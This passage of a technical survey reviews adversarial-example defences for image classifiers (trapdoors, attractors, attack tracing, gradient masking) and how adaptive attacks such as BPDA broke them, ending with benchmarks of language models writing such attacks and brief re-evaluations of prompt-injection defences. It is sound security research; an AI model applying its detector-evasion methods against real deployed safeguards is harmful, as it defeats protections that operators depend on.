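∇_z L(G(z)) = Jᵀ ∇ₓL

where the matrix J describes how each pixel changes with each entry of z. The search still uses the classifier's input gradient, but J removes any part that the generator cannot reproduce. However steep a trapdoor's slope is, it has no influence if the generator cannot draw the pattern.

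*Trap-MID* therefore spreads a faint pattern over the whole image instead of using small squares. The pattern makes up 2% of the blended image. During training, a second network learns to distinguish patterned images from clean ones, and the owner adjusts the patterns to fool it. The owner also crops, rotates and flips the training images so that the trapdoor survives these changes.

The paper tested the defence on a model trained to recognise 1,000 celebrities, using a separate classifier to check whether each reconstructed face resembled the right person. The defence lowered the model's own accuracy from 86.2% to 81.4%.

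| Inversion attack | Reconstructions matching the right person, no defence | With trapdoors |
|---|---|---|
| GMI | 14.3% | 0.2% |
| KED-MI | 56.5% | 9.2% |
| PLG-MI | 95.8% | 6.2% |
| LOMMA with GMI | 67.6% | 41.6% |
| LOMMA with KED-MI | 79.5% | 61.3% |

Most of the failed reconstructions carried the trapdoor's features. A signature detector like that of Shan and colleagues flagged 78.7% of the faces from PLG-MI, the strongest of these attacks on an undefended model, at a false positive rate of 5%. The two LOMMA attacks did better because they also use student models, which learn to imitate the defended model's outputs. The student models train on images without the trapdoor's pattern, so they learn little about the trapdoor. They weaken steering much as a substitute model does when it is trained without the defended model's attractors.

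The defence depended heavily on the pattern's shape and blend strength. With square patches like those of Shan and colleagues, blended at 10%, the PLG-MI attack still succeeded 93.1% of the time. With a pattern spread over the whole image, it succeeded 93.9% of the time at a 5% blend but only 1.9% at 3%. According to the paper, this is because the attack's own realism check rejects visible patterns. The exact threshold is uncertain because most of these comparisons used one model per setting, and results with the final design varied between training runs.

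#### What the theorem requires

*Trap-MID* proves an inequality about which images the model associates with a class y:

average log p(triggered image | y) ≥ average log p(real image | y) + δ − ε

ε limits how unnatural the triggered images are, and δ measures how much more confident the model is about triggered images than about real ones. Confidence is the average log probability the model gives to y, which cannot exceed zero, so δ cannot exceed the model's average loss on real images of that class. If the model gives y a probability of 0.9 on each real image, δ is at most 0.105. Because the guaranteed advantage is small for an accurate model and the inequality contains no gradient, the case for steering rests on the experiments.

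The defence's effect on BREP-MI, an attack that uses only the model's predicted labels, looks like steering but may have another cause. The attack begins by generating random faces until the model has assigned one to each target person. This took 553 rounds on the undefended model. On the defended model, the attack had found starting faces for only 942 of the 1,000 people after 820,000 rounds. This stage does not follow a gradient, so the trapdoors must also have changed which ordinary faces the model assigns to each person.

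#### Attackers who know about the trapdoors

An informed attacker can add a term that draws the reconstructed face's features toward the average features of public images that the model assigns to the target person. The attacker does not need the trapdoor's signature to do this. Adding the term raised PLG-MI's success rate against the defended model from 6.2% to 74.3%. The rate was 70.4% when the attacker also had the signatures. He et al. used much the same idea against trapdoors in image classifiers.

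The paper stresses that its defence still did better than the alternatives, against which the same attack succeeded 88% to 92% of the time, but most of the protection was gone. The defence held up better when the attacker's public faces came from a different collection. The ordinary attack then succeeded 0.9% of the time, compared with 21.9% for the attacker who knew only that trapdoors existed and 31.0% for the one with the signatures. On an undefended model, the attack without signatures succeeded 89.4% of the time. The defence is therefore most useful against attackers who lack images similar to the private ones.

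Steering can prevent model inversion without a detector, because an attacker who follows a trapdoor gets a face that the model classifies as the target but that reveals little about the real person. When the attacker only wants a misclassification, following a trapdoor still produces one, so the owner also has to check the input.

### Tracing an attack to a copy of the model

A seller may give each customer a slightly different copy of the same classifier. A malicious customer can search for adversarial examples on their own copy and use them against the other copies. An investigator tries to identify from an attacked image the copy used to make it.

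*Sitatapatra* (2019) reported an early sign that adversarial images can be traced to the model that produced them. A classifier trained on 5,000 adversarial images could often identify the source model of new ones, and did so more easily when the attack made large, coarse changes. *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Users* (2021) proposed putting different attractors in each copy so that an attack could be traced to the copy it came from. *Identification of the Adversary from a Single Adversarial Example* uses a different random mask in each copy for the same purpose.

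Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Tracing the Origin of Adversarial Attack for Forensic Investigation and Deterrence*, built and tested a version with added networks. Copy i of the model returns

Mᵢ(x) = C(x) + αTᵢ(x)

C is the shared classifier, Tᵢ is a small network called a tracer, and α is at most 0.15 in the main tests. Training makes the tracer's output change sharply when a little noise is added to an image. Every copy uses the same tracer network but assigns its outputs to the classes in a different order. An attack that raises the score of "cat" therefore targets a different tracer output on each copy.

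The investigator takes the attacked image's top two classes as the attack's class and the original class, and computes for every copy

Tᵢ(x′) for the attack's class − Tᵢ(x′) for the original class

The copy with the largest difference is the likely source. With five copies, guessing would be right 20% of the time. At α = 0.15, this method was right 90.2% to 98.0% of the time across three datasets, two network architectures for each, and four attacks that used only labels. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the tracers lowered clean accuracy from 94.3% to 94.1%.

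Two further results connect this success to steering. Fang and colleagues varied how far the tracer's output vector turned in response to slight noise. Tracing accuracy was 31.8% when training aimed for a turn of 15 degrees and 98.0% at 75 degrees, so a more sensitive tracer made attacks easier to trace, although accuracy fell to 95.0% at 90 degrees. Tracing also worked better on attacks that estimate gradients. With α = 0.05 on the same model, it was correct for 94.4% to 97.3% of images from three such attacks, but for only 83.3% of those from SurFree, which relies on the geometry of the decision boundary instead.

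#### Why a mark is easier to achieve than a failure

An added component can trace an attack with a much smaller gradient than it would need to prevent one, because it only has to leave a larger mark than the other copies' components would, not keep the search from changing the classifier's answer. Suppose the tracer's gradient is a tenth as long as the classifier's and at right angles to it. A step along their sum has a cosine of 0.995 with the classifier's gradient, so the attack loses almost no strength. The step's cosine with the tracer's gradient is about 0.1, more than five times the 0.018 typical of an unrelated direction among 3,072 values. To reduce the attack's effect on the classifier to a tenth, the tracer's gradient would have to be about ten times as long as the classifier's, which is a hundred times its length in this example.

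The real advantage is smaller, because the investigator does not have the original image and the tracers are related. But the experiments show the same gap. With α = 0.05, 686 of 1,000 images from one attack also fooled another copy, so the tracers did not stop the attack from spreading. The investigator still named the right source for 638 of those 686 images (93%).

Detection is harder than tracing because a detector must separate attacked images from clean ones, which vary widely, and keep false alarms rare. In tracing, the investigator already knows that the image is an attack and only compares the copies. Good tracing results are therefore no evidence that the same tracers would detect attacks well.

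#### Customers who combine their copies

In their work on adaptive attractors, Zhang and colleagues distinguish an attacker who uses one copy from several attackers who pool information from their copies. Fang and colleagues tested two customers who searched for images that fooled both of their copies. Tracing accuracy fell from 98.0% to 50.0%. Fang and colleagues suggest that the two tracers partly cancelled each other out, so the attack concentrated on the shared classifier.

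The figure might instead reflect how the results were scored. An image that fools both copies might carry both marks. If the scoring accepted only one of the two copies as the source, accuracy would be about 50% even if the method never accused an innocent customer. Counting how often it named an innocent copy would test this explanation. When each copy had its own classifier, and the classifiers were trained to have gradients in different directions, accuracy against two colluders returned to 97.5%. The paper did not test larger groups.

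All of these tests assume that customers can see only the model's labels. A customer with the weights could delete the tracer, just as they could delete the watermark decoder, and attack C alone. Every copy in the basic design contains the same C, so the resulting images would probably fool all the copies and carry no customer's mark.

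## What re-evaluations of many defences show

Trapdoors passed most of their designers' tests, then failed against outside attackers who knew how the detector worked. Many other published defences have similarly passed their designers' tests and later failed against outside attackers. Since 2017, researchers have re-tested published defences several at a time and often found gradient masking, a fault that makes a model's gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. The designers of steering defences deny that their methods have this fault.

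### Three kinds of obfuscated gradient

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, adopt an earlier definition, under which a defence masks gradients if it leaves the attacker without useful ones for finding adversarial examples. Some networks learn to do this in training, for example by making their gradients point the wrong way. Athalye and colleagues use the term obfuscated gradients for masking that follows directly from a defence's design, and they describe three kinds:

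- Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect, often because the defence includes a step with no usable derivative, such as rounding.
- Stochastic gradients change from one run to the next because the defence alters the input or the network at random.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long chains of computation, which multiply many slopes together until the result is too small or too large to use.

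A defence can change the gradient greatly without adding much security. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* recounts the original results for defensive distillation, which shrank gradients by a factor of 10³⁰ and cut the success of attacks on one network from 95% to under 0.5%. Targeted attacks later defeated it because the adversarial examples still existed.

### Repairing the gradient

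Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) deals with a layer that has no useful derivative. The attacker runs the real layer when computing the model's output, but replaces it with a similar, differentiable function when computing the gradient.

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest multiple of 0.1 before classification. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so backpropagation returns a zero gradient. But rounding never changes a pixel by more than 0.05, so on the backward pass the attacker can treat it as the identity function, which has a slope of 1. This gradient is slightly wrong at each step, but over many steps it still leads to adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues found that the attack was much less effective, or failed, when the layer was also replaced on the forward pass.

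Researchers re-evaluating randomised defences averaged the gradient over many random draws. For defences with long chains of computation, they used BPDA or rewrote the search in terms of other variables.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" tested nine defences from papers accepted at the 2018 ICLR machine-learning conference that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical guarantee. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients. The paper's new attacks defeated six of these seven completely and one partially. The table shows four of the six.

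| Defence | Dataset | Accuracy under the designers' attacks | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel into a row of on-off values | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations such as compression and patching | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which moves images toward more probable ones | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

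The partial success was against Defense-GAN, which rebuilds each image with a generator. It still classified 55% of attacked MNIST images correctly. The other two of the nine defences used adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the robustness of either below what its designers had claimed.

### Is steering a form of masking?

Zhang and colleagues base their denial on the smooth gradient that attractors give the attacker. Shan and colleagues make a similar case for trapdoors. They argue that trapdoors enlarge a few chosen weaknesses in a model, whereas other defences hide its weaknesses, and they cite their detection of BPDA attacks as evidence.

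The argument against steering defences is that the steered model still has its ordinary adversarial examples. Like gradient masking, these defences rely on the attacker following a gradient that leads away from those examples. A smooth model can still count as masking its gradients, because Athalye and colleagues call a gradient shattered if following it does not lead to the highest loss overall, even when every operation is differentiable.

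Whether the gradient is useful depends on the attacker's goal. PGD usually fooled the CIFAR-10 attractor model, but the detector caught all of those attacks, so the gradient helped cause errors but not undetected ones. An attacker who adds the detector to the objective can get a useful gradient again, as the attacks on trapdoors showed. Changing the objective may be enough against steering, whereas an attacker facing gradient masking already has the right objective and has to repair its gradient.

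The BPDA results support the designers' case less than they seem to, because the tests on trapdoors and attractors amounted to ordinary PGD. Athalye and colleagues note that BPDA can also replace an already differentiable layer if the replacement has a more useful gradient. An attacker could therefore run the watermark decoder normally on the forward pass and treat it as a constant on the backward pass.

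In the two-coordinate example, where the margin is 1 − x₁ − 0.1 sin(100x₂), treating the ripple as a constant changes the output by at most 0.1 but removes a slope of up to 10. The search then moves only along x₁ and reaches an error at x₁ = 1 without leaving a mark in x₂. To do this, the attacker must know which part of the model is the decoder. The method would not work directly on a trapdoor, which has no separate layer to replace.

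### Which warning signs would reveal steering

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a defence may be masking its gradients. One is that adversarial examples transferred from another model succeed more often than a white-box attack, as happened with thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training. The designers' white-box attack left the model 80% accurate, but transferred examples reduced its accuracy to 67%, so the white-box attack must have been poor. BPDA reduced accuracy to 30%.

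Evaluators usually apply these signs to the rate at which attacks fool the classifier. A steering defence lets attacks fool the classifier, so most of the signs do not appear. They become more informative when the evaluator counts only attacks that fool the classifier and go undetected. The table assumes that the search reaches the defender's mark without stalling.

| Warning sign | Counting classifier errors | Counting undetected successes |
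|---|---|---|
| One-step attacks beat repeated steps | Misses steering | Usually misses it |
| Attacks without gradients beat attacks with them | Misses it | Can reveal it |
| Attacks with no size limit fall short of full success | Misses it | Should reveal it |
| Random sampling succeeds where gradients fail | Misses it | May reveal it |
| A larger budget does not raise success | Misses it | Should reveal it |

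FGSM's single step and PGD's long search both start along the steered gradient, so comparing their results reveals little. On the MNIST attractor model, PGD's searches stalled and it did very badly, but it still beat FGSM, so comparing them did not expose the problem.

On the CIFAR-10 attractor model, comparing PGD with SPSA by counting classifier errors showed no sign that the defence was steering PGD. Counting only the errors that the detector missed does show a sign, because the label-only attack Sign-OPT evaded the detector more often than PGD did.

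The test with no limit on perturbation size needs a small correction for detectors. An attacker who can change an image without limit can replace it with a real photograph of another class, and a detector with a false positive rate of 5% accepts about 95% of such photographs. If an unlimited attack succeeds undetected less than about 95% of the time, its search is missing inputs that would work.

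Raising the perturbation budget should never make a good attack less successful, since the attacker can leave the extra budget unused. But when a defence steers the attack, a larger budget may move the image closer to the attractor, where the detector recognises it more easily. Similarly, in the trapdoor results, attacks that aimed for higher confidence were easier to detect.

Random sampling rarely finds adversarial examples on ordinary networks, so its failure is weak evidence that a defence works. It could still reveal steering on images close to a decision boundary, where random noise sometimes changes the class without following the gradient that the defence dominates.

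These signs show that an attack is weak, but not why. Any detector may produce the same pattern if the attacks used to test it weren't designed to evade it.

### Ten detectors

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) re-tested ten detectors proposed in seven papers. Three used a second neural network to recognise attacks, and three used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. The other four used statistical tests, random changes to the network, or blurring.

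One re-evaluation tested ten detectors against three kinds of attacker: one who did not know about the detector, one who knew all its parameters, and one who knew how the defender had trained it but had to train a copy. Even against the first attacker, six of the detectors were much less effective than their designers believed. Against the attacker with full knowledge, five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

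One detector appeared to succeed because of a peculiarity of the MNIST dataset. It identified adversarial digits by their use of principal components that real digits hardly used. Those components mostly described the pixels around the border, which are almost always black in MNIST. The attacks were detectable because they changed these pixels, but an attacker could leave them unchanged. The difference between real and adversarial images disappeared on CIFAR-10. Some of the best direct evidence for steering also comes from MNIST, including the measurement of the attractors' gradients.

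The most resistant detector ran the network many times with different neurons switched off and flagged images on which the answers varied. Carlini and Wagner's first attack on it failed because the attack's objective varied too much in scale for gradient descent. They then succeeded by averaging the ordinary attack loss over many fixed versions of the network. This attack needed larger changes to the images than before, though people still could not see them on CIFAR-10. They called the detector the only one they had not completely broken. They also warned that attacking a detector with the most obvious objective often makes it look much stronger than it is.

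### Thirteen defences already tested adaptively

By 2020, almost every new defence came with an adaptive evaluation by its designers. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined whether these evaluations were good enough. They chose thirteen defences from three leading conferences, each to illustrate a different idea, and reduced the accuracy of all thirteen to well below what the designers had claimed. The designers of twelve defences accepted the result, and the remaining team did not reply.

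Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques for their attacks. Defence designers had often reused an adaptive attack that had worked on an earlier defence without fitting it to their own. A simpler attack with a better objective was usually more effective.

#### k-Winners-Take-All

One of the thirteen defences, k-Winners-Take-All, masks gradients on purpose. It replaces ReLU with a function that keeps only the k largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. In the version that Tramèr and colleagues attacked, k was a tenth of the layer's size.

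A tiny change to the image can alter which activations are among the k largest, and the network's output then jumps. Between jumps, the loss is almost flat. A staircase with steps 0.1 wide and 0.1 high shows what this does to an attack:

f(x) = 0.1 · floor(10x)

The staircase rises by 1 for each unit of x, but its slope is zero on every step. An attacker can recover the overall slope by comparing two points further apart. At x = 0.55, for example, points 0.2 to either side give (0.7 − 0.3)/0.4 = 1.

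Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps instead of the 40 that the designers had used. The loss fluctuated widely, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They then ran 100 steps, using 20,000 random changes with a standard deviation of 8/255 at each step to estimate the gradient over a wider area. This attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from the claimed 13.1% to 0% for the basic model, and from 50.0% to 0.16% for one with adversarial training. The defence had therefore removed most of the robustness that adversarial training normally provides.

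The text describes estimating this slope from differences in the model's output, but the printed formula averages backpropagated gradients. That average would be zero on the staircase, so the text's description better explains why the attack worked.

Averaging weakened the attractors much less than it weakened k-Winners-Take-All, whose jumps have no consistent direction and so cancel out. The slope of a wide attractor remains after averaging.

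#### A detector that recognised only standard attacks

Another of the thirteen defences is more like trapdoor detection. It added random noise to an image and flagged the image if the gaps between its class scores changed too much. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that standard attacks produce images that are unusual in one of two ways. PGD makes the network overconfident, and the Carlini-Wagner attack leaves the image so close to the decision boundary that noise changes its class.

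The evaluators chose a real image from another class and searched for a small change to the attacked image that would give it the same scores. This fooled the classifier every time. The designers had claimed a detection rate of 71.4%, but the detector caught only 17% of these attacks, or 10% when it used ten sources of noise. When the attack also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none.

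According to Tramèr and colleagues, the designers of this defence made a common mistake by assuming that peculiarities of standard attacks would appear in all adversarial examples. A steering defence deliberately creates such a peculiarity, which makes standard attacks easier to recognise, but other adversarial examples need not share it. Tramèr and colleagues later used the same idea against trapdoors by imitating the features of clean images.

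### Re-evaluations since 2025

The studies from 2017 to 2020 tested defences that are now old, but researchers still find the same faults. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) tested classifiers for voting images and found unintended gradient masking. Numerical rounding often made the models give one class a probability of exactly 1. The gradient p − e at the logits is then exactly zero, which gives the attack no direction to follow. On one network, the success rate of a stronger version of PGD did not rise steadily as its budget grew, which is one of the warning signs of masking. A modified loss solved the problem.

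*Keep It Real* (2025) re-tested defences that compress and rebuild an image before classifying it, which can remove an attacker's changes. The researchers replaced the gradient of one such defence with random noise and got comparable results. The real gradient had therefore carried little useful information, and the apparent robustness was probably due to masking. Another defence also showed some masking, but part of its robustness seemed genuine. The noise test would not detect steering, because attacks that follow a steered gradient fool the classifier far more often than attacks that use random noise.

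Comparing gradient-free attacks with gradient-based ones, a common check for gradient masking, has a similar weakness. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) reports that gradient-free attacks succeeded 18.7% to 31.5% of the time, no more often than gradient-based ones, and treats this as evidence of robustness. A steering defence can pass this check and still be vulnerable. Gradient-free SPSA and gradient-based PGD both almost always failed to evade the detector of the CIFAR-10 attractor model, but the smoothing attack did far better.

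#### AI systems as attackers

Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, because each needs fitting to its defence. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could do this fitting. The model receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and can write and run programs. The model succeeds if it reduces the defence's accuracy to less than half the defence's accuracy on clean images.

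*AutoAdvExBench* has 51 defence implementations from published research and 24 that experts rewrote as teaching exercises. The table gives success rates from the conference version of the paper, published in July 2025.

| Attacker | Teaching exercises | Research code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of AI agents | 87% | 37% |

The 63% of research implementations that survived may not be robust. In the preprint from March 2025, no model broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the models kept calling functions missing from that version. A successful attack is not always a definitive break either, since Carlini and colleagues may have used a simplified or poorly tuned version of the defence.

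The preprint also reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 research defences to run in the required form, obtained gradients for 22, made a single sign step work on 13, and completed PGD on 11. When a gradient existed but didn't help the attack, the model never found the right fix. An attractor model would not obstruct any of these four stages, so an agent that followed them would fool the classifier but still produce marked images. To avoid this, it would have to examine the detector.

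These results are for models from 2025 and are probably a poor guide to later ones. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents devised language-model attacks that outperformed more than 30 existing methods, and describes this as a lower bound on what such agents can do.

#### Defences for language models

Re-evaluations of language-model defences have had similar outcomes. *AutoDojo* (2026) re-tested ten defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI agent reads. Tests with a fixed set of attacks often overestimated the defences' protection, and many defences were either insecure or made the agent much less useful.

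*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), which bypassed language-model defences with stronger adaptive attacks, says that image defences are easier to test because simple algorithms such as PGD break them more reliably than people could. This is true only if someone first chooses the right objective, as the tests of plain PGD on trapdoored models showed.

### What the record says about an untested defence

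Carlini and colleagues report that more than thirty published defences had failed under later analysis by 2025. This total does not give a failure rate, because their search found 1,652 papers that might describe defences, and nobody has re-tested most of them. Showing that a single defence fails also rarely counts as a research contribution, so researchers tend to publish attacks that break several defences or reveal a new fault.

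The studies that re-evaluated many defences chose them in different ways. The ICLR study took almost every defence of a certain type from one conference, and the detector study took the earliest proposals, so neither could have selected only the weak ones. Tramèr and colleagues looked for thirteen distinct ideas and published every result, but they did not choose the defences at random. AutoAdvExBench could include only defences whose code still ran, which left 46 of the 211 candidate papers with public code.

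Even if the thirteen defences had been chosen at random, some other defences could still be sound. If one defence in five were sound, a random sample of thirteen would all fail about 5.5% of the time (0.8¹³ ≈ 0.055). The record therefore justifies strong suspicion of new defences, but not the conclusion that every one will fail.

For judging an untested steering defence, why earlier defences failed matters more than how many did. Detectors repeatedly failed because they recognised standard attacks but left other adversarial examples for attackers to find. A steering defence has the same weakness unless it also removes those other examples. Direct evidence supports this, since outside attackers broke both the original trapdoor defence and its repaired version. Adaptive tests by a defence's own designers would be only modest reassurance, because nearly all of the thirteen defences had such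 tests and still failed.

### Why adversarial training held up better

Adversarial training changes the classifier instead of misdirecting the search. It solves

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

The inner part searches for the most harmful change within the budget, and the outer part adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the changed image correctly. If this works for an image, no adversarial example remains within that budget, so a better search will not help the attacker.

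Athalye and colleagues measured 47% accuracy for an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 under attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, and found no sign of obfuscated gradients. More recent adversarially trained models do better, but many images remain vulnerable, and training against perturbations bounded in one norm gives only limited protection against perturbations bounded in another.

The robustness gained from adversarial training depends on the attack used in training. If that attack misses many adversarial examples, the network does not learn to resist them. Tramèr and colleagues found that many defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone, partly because their designers had trained against a weak attack.

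A hardened classifier could still make a detector harder to evade. Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that, on such a classifier, small changes rarely give an image the scores of a different class, so their attack on the noise-based detector would probably fail. They leave open whether another attack would succeed. Hardening the classifier might also make a trapdoor defence harder to evade, since an attacker who avoided the trapdoor would have fewer ordinary adversarial examples to find.
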